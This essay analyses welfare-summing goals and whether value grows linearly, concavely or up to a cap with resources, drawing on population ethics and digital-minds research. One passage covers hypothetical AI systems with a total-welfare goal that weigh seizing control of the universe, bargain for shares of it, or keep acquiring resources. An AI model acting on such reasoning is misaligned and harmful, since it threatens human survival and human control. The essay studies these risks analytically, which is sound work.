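# Additive aggregation of welfare and unsatiable returns to resources

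## What it means for a goal to be linear, concave or capped in resources

Additive aggregation of welfare ranks outcomes by the sum of how well life goes for each being in them, with larger totals ranked higher. Classical utilitarians reason like this, as do many writers on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. An agent with such a goal can apparently always use more resources, because more matter and energy can support more beings with good lives, which makes the total larger. Many other goals run out of uses for resources much sooner. Someone who wants a warm house and a few close friends can get nearly all of that on a middling income, and a galaxy would add very little. Whether welfare-summing goals really are unusual in this way depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "wanting more".

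### Welfare, goals and resources

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a being in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist theories (welfare is pleasure and the absence of suffering), desire theories (welfare is getting what one wants) and objective list theories (welfare includes things like friendship or knowledge, whatever the person feels about them). The arithmetic below works with any of these, provided that welfare comes in amounts that can be compared between beings. This is a substantive assumption, because preferences alone supply no common scale. Multiplying every number in somebody's utility function by ten leaves all their choices the same. Adding utilities across individuals therefore requires some further way of lining up the scales, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020)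 point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

Given comparable amounts, the sum is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the lifetime welfare of one being, w₂ that of another, and n is the number of beings who ever live in the outcome. A life with more bad in it than good has a negative w. The number n can vary from one outcome to the next, and this matters a great deal. Creating a new being with a lifetime welfare of 5 raises W by 5, which is exactly what W gains when an existing being goes from 60 to 65. A million beings at 2 each (W = 2,000,000) beat a thousand beings at 1,000 each (W = 1,000,000). A welfare-summing goal is a final goal that values an outcome by its W.

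A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. In an example from Nick Bostrom, an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay might still have good reason to acquire computers. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) concludes only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means, across "a wide range" of final goals and situations. Even if this claim is true, it doesn't specify how *much* of the means a given goal calls for, and goals may differ in that respect.

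Resources here are the matter, energy, space and time that an agent can use. If an agent has an amount R of resources, V(R) is the highest value it could achieve by using all of it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay about how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, sorts moral views by how V(R) grows with R. On a linear view, each extra unit of resources adds the same value as the last. On a sublinear, or concave, view, extra units add less and less. On a superlinear view, they add more and more, but the essay sets such views aside as very implausible. A goal is capped if V(R) reaches its highest possible value at some finite R and stays there.

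V(R) is the most an agent can achieve with resources R, so an agent that wastes some of them achieves less than V(R). V(R) can rise with R even if the agent doesn't care about resources for their own sake, as with the sand counter and a utilitarian.

### Extra welfare, extra resources and risk

Even if every unit of welfare counts the same, it takes a further argument to show that every unit of resources counts the same, and then another to show that the agent doesn't mind risk.

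A welfare-summing goal gives equal weight to every unit of welfare by construction, but how much welfare a unit of resources can produce is a question of fact. In a world where the population is fixed at ten, the first resources keep people alive, the next make them comfortable, and further resources add little. V(R) therefore flattens out even though W still adds up welfare with equal weights. Shulman and Bostrom start from the limits on how long people can live, how much joy they can feel and how much they can benefit from additional support. They then ask what would change with digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run as software. Copying such a mind takes little besides hardware, and sustaining it could take far fewer resources than sustaining a human. In one of their hypothetical cases, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year,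 which is 120 mind-months instead of one.

If an agent can create new beings, the best use of an extra unit of resources may be to create another life instead of making someone who is already comfortable slightly more so. The argument that total welfare grows in proportion to resources is based on this possibility, and it depends on facts about minds and technology as well as on the rule of adding welfare. The relationship may be only approximately proportional. Shulman and Bostrom expect that paying for faster hardware would give a single digital mind nearly linear gains in subjective lifetime at low speeds, with rising costs as speeds approach the limits of the technology. Forethought treats total utilitarianism as the standard example of a linear view, but allows that specialisation and trade could make a large civilisation more productive per unit of resources than a small one.

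A goal can also be concave in resources because of how the agent values welfare. Suppose resources convert into welfare at a constant rate, but the agent values an outcome at the square root of W. Doubling its resources then doubles the welfare it can produce but raises the value of the outcome by only about 41%. The agent that sums welfare in the world of ten people has a concave goal for a different reason, which is how resources convert into welfare there.

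That leaves risk. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty ranks gambles by expected utility. An agent gives each possible result a number, its utility, multiplies each number by the probability of that result, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Now take an agent whose utility is V, and offer it a choice between half of some stock of resources for certain and a coin flip for all of the stock or nothing. It prefers the sure half when V(half) is greater than ½V(all) + ½V(nothing). Rearranged, that inequality reads

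V(half) − V(nothing) > V(all) − V(half)

In words, the first half of the stock adds more than the second half does. So the condition for turning down the coin flip is the same as the condition for diminishing returns. If an agent maximises expected utility, its caution can't change unless its utility curve does. A linear goal makes the agent indifferent between the sure half and the coin flip, and a concave goal makes it take the sure half.

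Some philosophers think this runs two different attitudes together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the complaint with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the first several cups equally, but would need a very valuable upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Their reasons are quite different, and expected utility theory can represent both of them only by drawing a concave curve. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the value of more coffee in the utility function and puts the attitude to risk in a separate function r of the probabilities. For a gamble with two results it gives

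u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better result. If r(p) = p², a half chance of the better result gets a weight of only a quarter. An agent with a perfectly linear goal and that risk function would accept any sure share above 25% in place of a coin flip for everything.

An agent with linear goals is indifferent to risk if it maximises expected utility, but other agents with linear goals may not be. Discussions of large futures usually assume expected utility, partly because it provides a way of measuring value. Forethought sets the value of extinction at 0 and of a best feasible future at 1. Another future then has value 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. This requires a ranking of gambles that meets the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s (roughly,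 that it is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps, and that mixing the same third option into two gambles never reverses their order). Even then, a theory of what is good doesn't fully settle what to do. As the essay notes, someone could hold that a reckless gamble has the higher value and also that it would be wrong to take it.

### Three example goals

Let x be the share an agent controls of all the resources it could ever reach, so that x runs from 0 to 1. Three simple goals show how far apart the shapes can be:

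- Linear: V = x.
- Concave: V = ln(1 + 10^10 x) / ln(1 + 10^10), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- Capped: V = 1,000,000x until x reaches one millionth, and V = 1 from there on.

| Share of reachable resources (x) | Linear | Concave | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.000000001 | about 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.01 | about 0.80 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 0.97 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
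| Gain from 50% to 100% | 0.5 | about 0.03 | 0 |

With 1% of the resources, an agent with the linear goal has 1% of the value it could get from having them all. An agent with the concave goal has about 80%, and one with the capped goal has 100%. The concave formula adds about 0.1 for every tenfold increase in x (once x is well above one ten-billionth). Each doubling adds about 0.03, so going from 50% to 100% of the resources is worth about as much to that agent as going from 1% to 2%.

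Each column uses its own scale, with 1 standing for the best that the goal in question allows. The table therefore shows how much of each agent's own possible value is at stake in the second half of the universe, which determines the trade-offs the agent will accept. It doesn't show whether the linear agent gets more good out of that half than the concave agent does. If the agents maximise expected utility, then to give up a coin flip for everything or nothing, the linear agent needs a sure share of at least 50%, the concave agent about one hundred-thousandth, and the capped agent half of one millionth.

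Below one millionth, the capped goal is also linear in resources. Its slope is steeper than the linear goal's, but this makes no difference to choices among gambles. Somebody who watched the capped agent handle small holdings could not tell it from the linear agent, because their choices would differ only when the stakes were large enough to reach the cap.

These distinctions matter if developers give an AI system the benevolent-sounding goal of maximizing total welfare, whether deliberately or through training that went wrong. If the goal is linear, a system that settled for 1% of the reachable resources would forgo 99% of the value it could have achieved, and the resources that keep human beings alive might support far more welfare in some other form. A linear goal also makes bargaining harder. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a system that thinks it has an even chance of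 seizing control of the universe. With a linear goal, it would need an offer of more than half the universe to cooperate, while with a sufficiently concave one it would accept far less. The shape of goals also affects how easily different goals can be satisfied together. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) call values "resource-satiable" if a rich enough society could satisfy them with a small fraction of what it has. Their example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, which would take 5% of world output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size at the time. A society could satisfy many such values at once, whereas two linear goals that call for different uses of the same matter compete for every unit of it.

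### Three meanings of "never satiated"

People often say that no amount of resources would be enough for a welfare-summing agent, and they may mean that value has no upper limit in principle. This is true of the linear goal, since V would keep growing if x grew past 1, as it would in a larger universe. It is also true of the concave goal, because a logarithm rises without limit, though very slowly. Some goals do have an upper limit, but no amount of resources reaches it. Forethought proposes training AI systems towards such a utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Utility under this formula always rises with wealth but never reaches 1, so it is bounded but not capped.

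A more practical claim is that the agent won't reach any limit with the resources available to it. Whether that is true depends as much on the size of the world as on the goal. If the cap in the third example were ten times the reachable resources instead of one millionth of them, the capped agent would behave like the linear one for as long as it exists. Conversely, a goal can have no limit in principle and still leave little to gain in practice. The concave goal is a borderline case, because an agent with 1% of the reachable resources still has a fifth of the value left to gain, and one with 10% has a tenth. It seems best to keep "satiable" for goals like the original capped example, under which an agent gains little or nothing from resources beyond an amount that is small compared with what it can reach.

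Finally, "never satiated" can mean that further gains never stop affecting what the agent does. Even an agent with a capped goal can be unsatiated in this sense, as Bostrom shows with a system whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it uses more resources to check repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the system keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks. This argument assumes that the agent loses nothing relevant to its goal by acquiring the extra resources. If it has to risk a loss to get them, the shape of the goal matters again. For example, an agent that holds half of all resources and could gamble them for the whole would accept up to a 50% risk of losing everything under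 the linear goal, about 3% under the concave one, and none under the capped one.

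## Why summing welfare tends to make value grow in proportion to resources

Suppose an agent with a welfare-summing goal has worked out the best use of one solar system, and that this use yields 1,000 units of welfare. The agent then gains a second solar system just like the first, too far away for either to affect the other. It can do there exactly what it did before, which adds another 1,000 units and brings the total to 2,000. It may have better options, but it always has this one, so

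V(2R) ≥ 2V(R)

By the same reasoning, ten solar systems are worth at least ten times as much as one. This replication argument rules out diminishing returns but not increasing ones, since two systems that trade with each other might do better than two that merely repeat the same thing. Value grows linearly only if joint projects also stop adding extra value beyond some scale. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, assumes they do, on the grounds that the universe is roughly uniform over very large distances. Some arrangement of matter then gives the most value per unit of resources, and the agent does best by repeating it as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on a linear view an ideal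 society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the assumptions that welfare can be summed across beings, that the agent can create new beings and has reason to, that each new being requires as many resources as the last, and that nothing essential to a good life runs out.

Additivity means that the welfare in the second solar system counts in full, whatever exists in the first. If each repetition counted half as much as the one before, the agent would get 1,000 units from the first system, 500 from the second and 250 from the third, and the total would never reach 2,000. Whether an exact copy of a mind adds anything is a separate dispute. Economists have tried to justify additivity without assuming it. John Harsanyi showed in the 1950s that if individuals and society all maximise expected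 utility, and society's preferences follow those of individuals wherever they agree, then society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends the theorem to populations of varying size and drops the assumption of expected utility. It instead assumes two weak dominance conditions. Roughly, under these conditions, an option can't be worse overall if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world, or for every individual.

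Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, rely on a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this condition, a choice between two policies shouldn't depend on how well life went for people who are already dead under both. Together with other axioms, this leads to critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life adds its welfare minus a fixed threshold. Anyone who rejects additivity must reject one of these conditions. Average utilitarians, for example, reject independence, because on their view whether a new birth makes the world better depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

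If the agent can't create new beings, the curve flattens as it did in the world of ten people. If it can, but each new being takes more resources than the last, the curve bends more gently. For example, if the agent settles the most convenient places first, the total resources needed for n beings might grow with the square of n, so a hundred times the resources would support only ten times as many beings. If every being needs a little of some rare element, the line is straight until the element runs out and bends after that.

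A classical utilitarian might also find better uses for resources than creating more happy beings. Forethought mentions trying to produce infinite value, bargaining with distant civilisations that one can never contact (each side acts on its prediction of the other), and bargaining with whoever may be running our world as a simulation. In each case the agent would pursue the most promising options first, so its returns might diminish even though it still adds up welfare. But an agent that found a way to produce infinite value could still want as much of it as possible, so its returns might not diminish.

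### A fixed population and a growing one

In a simple model, a person's lifetime welfare is ln(c), where c is their lifetime consumption, scaled so that a life with c = 1 is neutral, neither good nor bad for the person living it. Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69 to the person's welfare, however rich they already are.

If N people share resources R equally, total welfare is W = N × ln(R/N). With N fixed, this is a concave function of R. If the agent can also choose N, it picks the consumption per person, c = R/N, that maximizes welfare per unit of resources, ln(c)/c. The maximum is at c = e, about 2.72, where each unit of resources yields 1/e, or about 0.37, units of welfare. As R grows, the agent keeps c at that level and adds more people, so W ≈ 0.37R.

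In the table below, the starting stock is 2,718 units, for which the best population is 1,000. In the last column, the population can grow to 10,000, at which point a scarce ingredient runs out.

| Resources, relative to the start | Total welfare, population fixed at 1,000 | Total welfare, population free | Total welfare, at most 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,693 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
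| 10 | 3,303 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,908 | 1,000,000 | 56,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,816 | 1,000,000,000 | 125,129 |

All three columns use the same moral rule and the same theory of what makes a life go well. With a million times the resources, the agent gets a million times the welfare if it can keep adding people, and about 15 times if it can't.

The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies a planner who chooses how many people to divide a single resource equally among. If the planner maximises total welfare and the resource grows by some factor λ, the best population grows by the same factor and consumption per head stays the same, because multiplying the value of every option by λ doesn't change their order. Conversely, under a few technical conditions, a planner whose choices scale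 in this way must be following some version of critical-level utilitarianism, a family that includes total utilitarianism.

That family is broad. With a critical level of 1 in the model above, the agent gives each person about 7.39 units of resources instead of 2.72, and the slope falls from 0.37 to about 0.14, but total value still grows in proportion to resources. The theorem also covers planners who care about inequality and so give less weight to extra welfare for those who already have a lot. This weighting changes how much each life counts, but the total still grows in proportion to resources because the agent can add more lives at whatever welfare level it thinks best.

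In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2023) measured growth in summed welfare since 1960, expressed in terms of consumption. It averaged more than 6% a year across countries, against 2% for consumption per person. Switching to this measure moves Mexico and South Africa sharply up the growth rankings and China, Germany and Japan sharply down. In slides for the same project, Klenow, Jones and colleagues (2023) imagine two countries whose productivity grows at the same pace. One keeps its population constant and gets richer per person, while the other keeps consumption per person constant and adds people. The first looks more successful in the usual statistics, although both had the same possibilities.

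The 6% figure comes mainly from a multiplier of nearly 3, meaning that on average, 1% more people raised total welfare nearly as much as 3% more consumption for everybody. If total welfare is N × u(c), the multiplier is u(c) divided by c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. In the small model this is just ln(c), and it equals 1 at the population that maximizes total welfare. A multiplier of 3 corresponds to people who consume about 20 times the neutral level, so a planner using that model would want many more people with less each. The model can't determine how many people there should be, because it leaves out that people in a real economy also produce things and crowd each other.

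### Average utilitarianism and a single large beneficiary

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person. Adding a second solar system that repeats the first leaves the average unchanged, so one might expect an agent with this goal to be satisfied with fairly few resources. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called OscarD gave average utilitarianism as an example of a view on which value isn't linear in resources, and suggested that on such views a good future is more likely to be close to the best one.

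The philosopher Will MacAskill replied that average utilitarianism is approximately linear too, as long as at least one possible being's welfare is. The agent creates that being, "Mr Utility Monster", and gives it everything. (The name comes from Robert Nozick's thought experiment about creatures that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose.) Suppose N other people have ever lived, with total welfare T, and the monster gets k units of welfare per unit of resources. Then

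average welfare = (T + kR) / (N + 1)

This is linear in R. With 100 billion earlier people the slope is tiny, but a constant slope, however small, makes the agent seek resources just as strongly as a steep one does. OscarD accepted this point.

The arithmetic is right, but it requires a being whose own welfare never shows diminishing returns. In the model by Blackorby and colleagues, an average utilitarian always chooses a population of one, so average welfare grows with resources exactly as that one person's welfare does. If that person's welfare follows the logarithm from the previous example, multiplying the starting resources by a million raises the average from about 7.9 to 21.7. A total utilitarian doesn't need such a being. Shulman and Bostrom cite Derek Parfit's remark that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as that of the best-off humans, but not hard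 to imagine a population millions of times larger.

Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher at Oxford, doubted in the same discussion that it was useful to describe value as linear in resources. Mogensen thought that value is strictly concave in resources when the population is fixed, and that doubling the population, which might double the value, isn't clearly the same as doubling resources. MacAskill had supposed that twice as many people would need twice as many resources. MacAskill also thought that even a fixed population might avoid diminishing returns if people could extend their lives indefinitely and welfare is proportional to the number of happy years. They were holding different things constant. If V(R) is the most value an agent can produce with resources R, then the agent also chooses the population, and MacAskill is right about a welfare-summing goal as long as each new being needs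 the same amount of resources.

Mogensen also objected that the curve's shape may not matter much, because a concave curve could level off so high that the best feasible futures are still many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed that this is possible in principle, but thought that people who believe in an upper limit rely on common-sense intuitions, which imply that the limit is quite low. Mogensen seems to be right that the height at which the curve levels off matters more than its shape for judging how much is at stake in the long run, but the shape matters a great deal for predicting which gambles and bargains an agent would accept.

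### If creating happy beings has no value

Many people doubt there is any moral reason to create happy beings. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and bringing people into existence doesn't benefit them. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, was close to certain that creating new beings has no value except as a means.

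An agent with this view is in the fixed-population column of the table, even if creating new minds would take few resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would have no duty to create beings who get enormous welfare from resources, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. But the strict form of the view also implies that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason. Some people soften the view by giving existing people extra weight. Others add that we should avoid creating lives that are bad for those who live them, and some of these also hold that the future as a whole must not contain more bad than good. An agent with that last view would want only enough happy beings to offset the unhappy ones, so its goal would be capped at a level that depends on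 how much suffering there is.

Mogensen offered an argument against the idea that adding happy people is neutral. It compares four outcomes. The numbers are the lifetime welfare of four possible people, and a dash means that the person never exists. (Mogensen gave the third person in D a 6, which makes the totals of C and D equal. The argument needs D to be better, so the table has a 7.)

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
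|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B and C are equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels. D is better than C, because the same people exist in both and D has more total welfare. So D is better than B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D differs from A only by one extra happy person, which is supposed to be neutral. So B isn't better than A, even though B avoids a life of misery and contains two good lives that A lacks. Mogensen finds this absurd and rejects neutrality.

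St Jules found the example a fairly compelling argument against a single ranking of outcomes, and would rather let the ranking depend on which options are available. Lukas Gloor, another participant, objected that D is better than C only for people who already exist or are sure to exist, so the comparison is irrelevant to someone deciding whom to create. Both replies keep neutrality by giving up one fixed ranking of all outcomes. Giving it up is a drawback, though people who hold person-affecting views often accept it for other reasons too.

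Person-affecting views limit the agent's desire for resources only until the new beings exist. Once a large population of digital minds has been created, its members are existing people, and their interests count like anyone else's.

### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. They list nine ways this could happen, and their argument depends on at least one of them working.

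Reproductive capacity matters most for the shape of the curve. Digital minds are so easy to copy that their population can keep growing until something other than reproduction limits it. The replication argument depends on this, and it's also why Shulman and Bostrom think fast-growing digital populations would make claims to welfare payments "effectively insatiable". A universal basic income paid equally to everyone would then fall below what a human needs to survive.

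Other changes also make the curve steeper. Digital minds may have a low cost of living, since they need no housing, transport or protection from disease. Designers could also change the balance between pleasure and pain, which Shulman and Bostrom call hedonic skew. Humans get bored and build up tolerance because evolution shaped them for reproduction rather than happiness. Hedonic range refers to pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. The argument is that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or sex act affects reproduction as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and designers of digital minds would not have to reproduce this imbalance.

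On desire theories, a designer could give minds preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. Philosophers who exclude unreasonable preferences might not count that one, but desires for love, knowledge and achievement could also be satisfied with few resources in virtual reality. Giving minds very strong preferences is a more doubtful way to increase welfare, because it is hard to compare the strength of preferences between individuals. On objective list theories, digital minds could gain welfare by having deeper friendships, or more of them, and by pursuing more elaborate projects.

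If all this raised welfare per unit of resources a thousandfold, every number in the free-population column would be a thousand times larger, but the line would still be straight, so the agent would accept the same gambles as before. The increase would affect who gets the resources, because the steeper the slope for digital minds, the more welfare an agent loses by spending anything on humans.

Even so, an agent whose goal is linear in resources loses little by sharing a small fraction of them. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to the most efficient minds with giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To a total utilitarian, the second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first. To ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as having everything, given how rich such a civilisation would be. An agent that pursued only the linear goal would still prefer to keep the last 0.01%.

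Two of the nine routes could also change the shape of the curve, and one of them is the size of minds. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, the agent does best with vast numbers of tiny minds, and total welfare is still linear in resources because the agent can always make another. If welfare grows faster than the resources used, the agent does best with a few giant minds. If welfare rose with the 1.1th power of size without limit, doubling the resources would multiply value by 2.14, and the curve would bend upwards. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

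The other is subjective speed. Digital minds might think thousands or millions of times faster than humans, and so experience many subjective years in one calendar year. An existing person who became digital could use more resources to gain subjective life in this way, so the route is open even to someone who gives no weight to creating new beings. It assumes that welfare depends on how long an experience seems to last. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, argues that no known account of subjective duration makes this claim plausible. If welfare depended on clock time instead, speeding up a mind would gain nothing. An agent might then do better to run minds slowly, since a pleasure could last just as long by the clock with a thousand times less computation per second.

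All of these routes depend on digital systems being able to have experiences, or welfare of some other kind. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert gave a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle and 65% that someone will create them by 2100. Many expected the collective welfare capacity of such systems to grow rapidly afterwards. If such systems are impossible, the replication argument still works for biological beings, but each unit of resources would add less welfare, and biological beings need more inputs that could run out.

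### Longer lives, more generations and discounting

Even with a fixed population, value can grow in proportion to resources, as MacAskill suggested, if every year of life counts the same. If ten people together use one unit of stored energy a year, twice the energy supports them for twice as long.

Most people don't seem to value their own years in proportion to their number. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers how existing people should weigh the risks of advanced AI against the chance of much longer lives. Someone who stayed as healthy as a 20-year-old would live for about 1,400 years on average, compared with the roughly 40 years people now have left. If value is linear in years, the longer life is worth 35 times as much as the shorter one. But few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom therefore also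 uses a concave curve with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40.

For a welfare-summing agent, this is a reason to prefer more generations to longer lives. If it values lifetimes on the same curve, one life of 1,400 years is worth 14 lives of 40 years, but the same period has room for 35 of those lives in succession. Forethought notes that, for this reason, a future with a few very long-lived beings could miss most of the achievable value on the total view. When lives follow one another, total value is linear in time, even though each person's welfare is concave in the length of their life. The comparison ignores the resources needed to create people and assumes that death is bad only because it ends a good life. If death is bad in itself, or if a life has to exceed some critical level to count as an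 improvement, rapid turnover looks much worse and could make the total negative.

The sum W gives a life the same weight whenever someone lives it. Blackorby and colleagues found that their framework rules out discounting the welfare of later people. An agent might still discount later welfare because it cares less about what happens later. If welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−0.03t), a steady life of 40 years has a present value of 23.3 good years, and one of 1,400 years has a present value of 33.3. The longer life is then worth only 1.4 times as much as the shorter one, and even an endless life would be worth no more than 33.4 good years.

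With a discount rate of 2%, an agent would accept a gain of one unit next year in exchange for a loss of half a unit in every year from two centuries on, for a million years. The losses total about 0.44 units with discounting and almost 500,000 without it.

Discounting doesn't make an agent less eager for matter it can use right away, since twice as much matter in every year still means twice the value. But distant matter takes time to reach. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed occupies a volume that grows with the cube of time, and a 3% discount rate outpaces that growth after the first century. If welfare per year is proportional to volume, less than a billionth of the discounted total comes after the first thousand years.

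## Concave and capped theories of value, and whether they behave as linear ones

Under a welfare-summing goal, a happy life counts the same however many others there are. Some philosophers reject this and hold that extra lives, or extra welfare, matter less when the world already contains a lot. Several writers have argued that an agent with this kind of goal would still behave as if its goal were linear, even though it sounds easier to satisfy. If the goal covers the whole universe, and the universe already contains an enormous amount of welfare, then nothing the agent does can move it far along the curve that relates value to total welfare, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. The argument works for some theories and fails for others, depending on how the curve flattens.

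### Variable-value views

People usually want extra lives to count for less because of the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for a consequence of total utilitarianism. Ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. More than 100 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a larger total, so their population is better under total utilitarianism. The same reasoning applies to any starting population, however large and well off.

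Thomas Hurka proposed variable-value views in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. In the simplest version, the value of a population is

V = (average welfare) × g(N)

where N is the number of beings who ever live, and g rises with N ever more slowly and never exceeds some bound. If g(N) were just N, this would be total utilitarianism. A variable-value view can stay close to that for small populations, but for large ones g is almost constant and only the average matters. Take g(N) = KN/(N + K), with K set at 100 billion. Ten billion people at 100 then have a value of about 909 billion, while people at 0.01 can never add up to more than one billion, no matter how many there are.

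Twenty-nine economists and philosophers have jointly argued that an adequate theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. The main drawback of avoiding it in Hurka's way is losing separability, the property that each part of the world adds to total value independently of the other parts. Suppose a trillion people exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of 10. Adding ten million people at 5 lowers the average by more than adding one million people at −10. With the same g as before, the variable-value view implies that it is better to add the million miserable people than the ten million happy ones.

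Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this Strong Sadistic Addition. They also show that a version of the repugnant conclusion returns when there are enough other beings with an average welfare of zero. Adding a huge number of lives barely worth living is then better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

### Bounded value

A variable-value view limits how much numbers can contribute, but V can still grow forever if lives keep getting better. Other theories put a limit on value itself. For positive W, one example is the curve that Forethought proposed for cautious AI systems, with total welfare W in place of wealth:

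V = 1 − e^(−W/K)

V reaches 63% of its limit when W equals the constant K, and over 99% when W is five times K.

This doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, because a larger W still has a larger V. It changes only choices that involve risk, and those choices are the main reason to hold the view. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people live in our solar system at any one time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. On a linear view, a guarantee of this future is far worse than a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise. Philosophers call such preferences fanatical. Will MacAskill has pointed out that the problem also arises without tiny probabilities. On a linear view, a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, is better than the original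 utopia for certain. If value has an upper limit and common-sense utopia reaches 80% of it, no gamble with a survival chance below 80% can be better than a guarantee of that utopia.

Another reason to cap value is more technical. If value has no limit, a gamble could offer a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every one of its possible results. The most natural extension of the expected utility axioms to gambles with infinitely many results rules this out by requiring value to have a limit.

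Capped theories are excessively cautious near the limit. A civilisation that had reached 99.9% of the highest possible value would refuse any gamble with more than about a 0.1% risk of extinction, even if success would create a trillion trillion times as many equally happy people.

### Forethought's argument that most bounded views are demanding

*No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, calls a moral view "fussy" if few futures would be at least half as good as the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many would.

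Linear views are fussy because, to come close to the best achievable future, a civilisation would have to control most of the reachable resources and put them to nearly the best use. The best use may be far better than most others. Forethought cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If value has a limit, a civilisation can make up for wasting some resources by using more of them, but on a linear view the waste is a permanent loss.

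The essay then considers a limit on the value of the universe as a whole. It argues that the universe is probably so large, and so full of other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only very slightly. Concave functions are approximately linear for small changes, so the essay concludes that these views are linear in practice and just as fussy.

A limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The essay compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, where only what happens inside the bubble counts, however many others there are. If the limit is low enough for common-sense utopia to come close to it, further galaxies would add little value on this kind of view. But the view conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option can't be worse than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

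Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. One option adds 10 units for certain, for a total of 10 or 20. Another adds 21 units if the rest of the universe contains 0, and 1 unit if it contains 10, for a total of 21 or 11. The second option is clearly better, since its equally likely totals are 11 and 21 rather than 10 and 20. But an agent that values its own contribution concavely enough prefers a sure 10 to an even chance of 21 or 1, so it chooses the first option.

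The next question is how such a view treats a future that contains both good and bad things. Let g be the amount of good, b the amount of bad, and v a function that flattens out. The view could give value separately to each,

V = v(g) + v(−b)

or jointly to the balance,

V = v(g − b)

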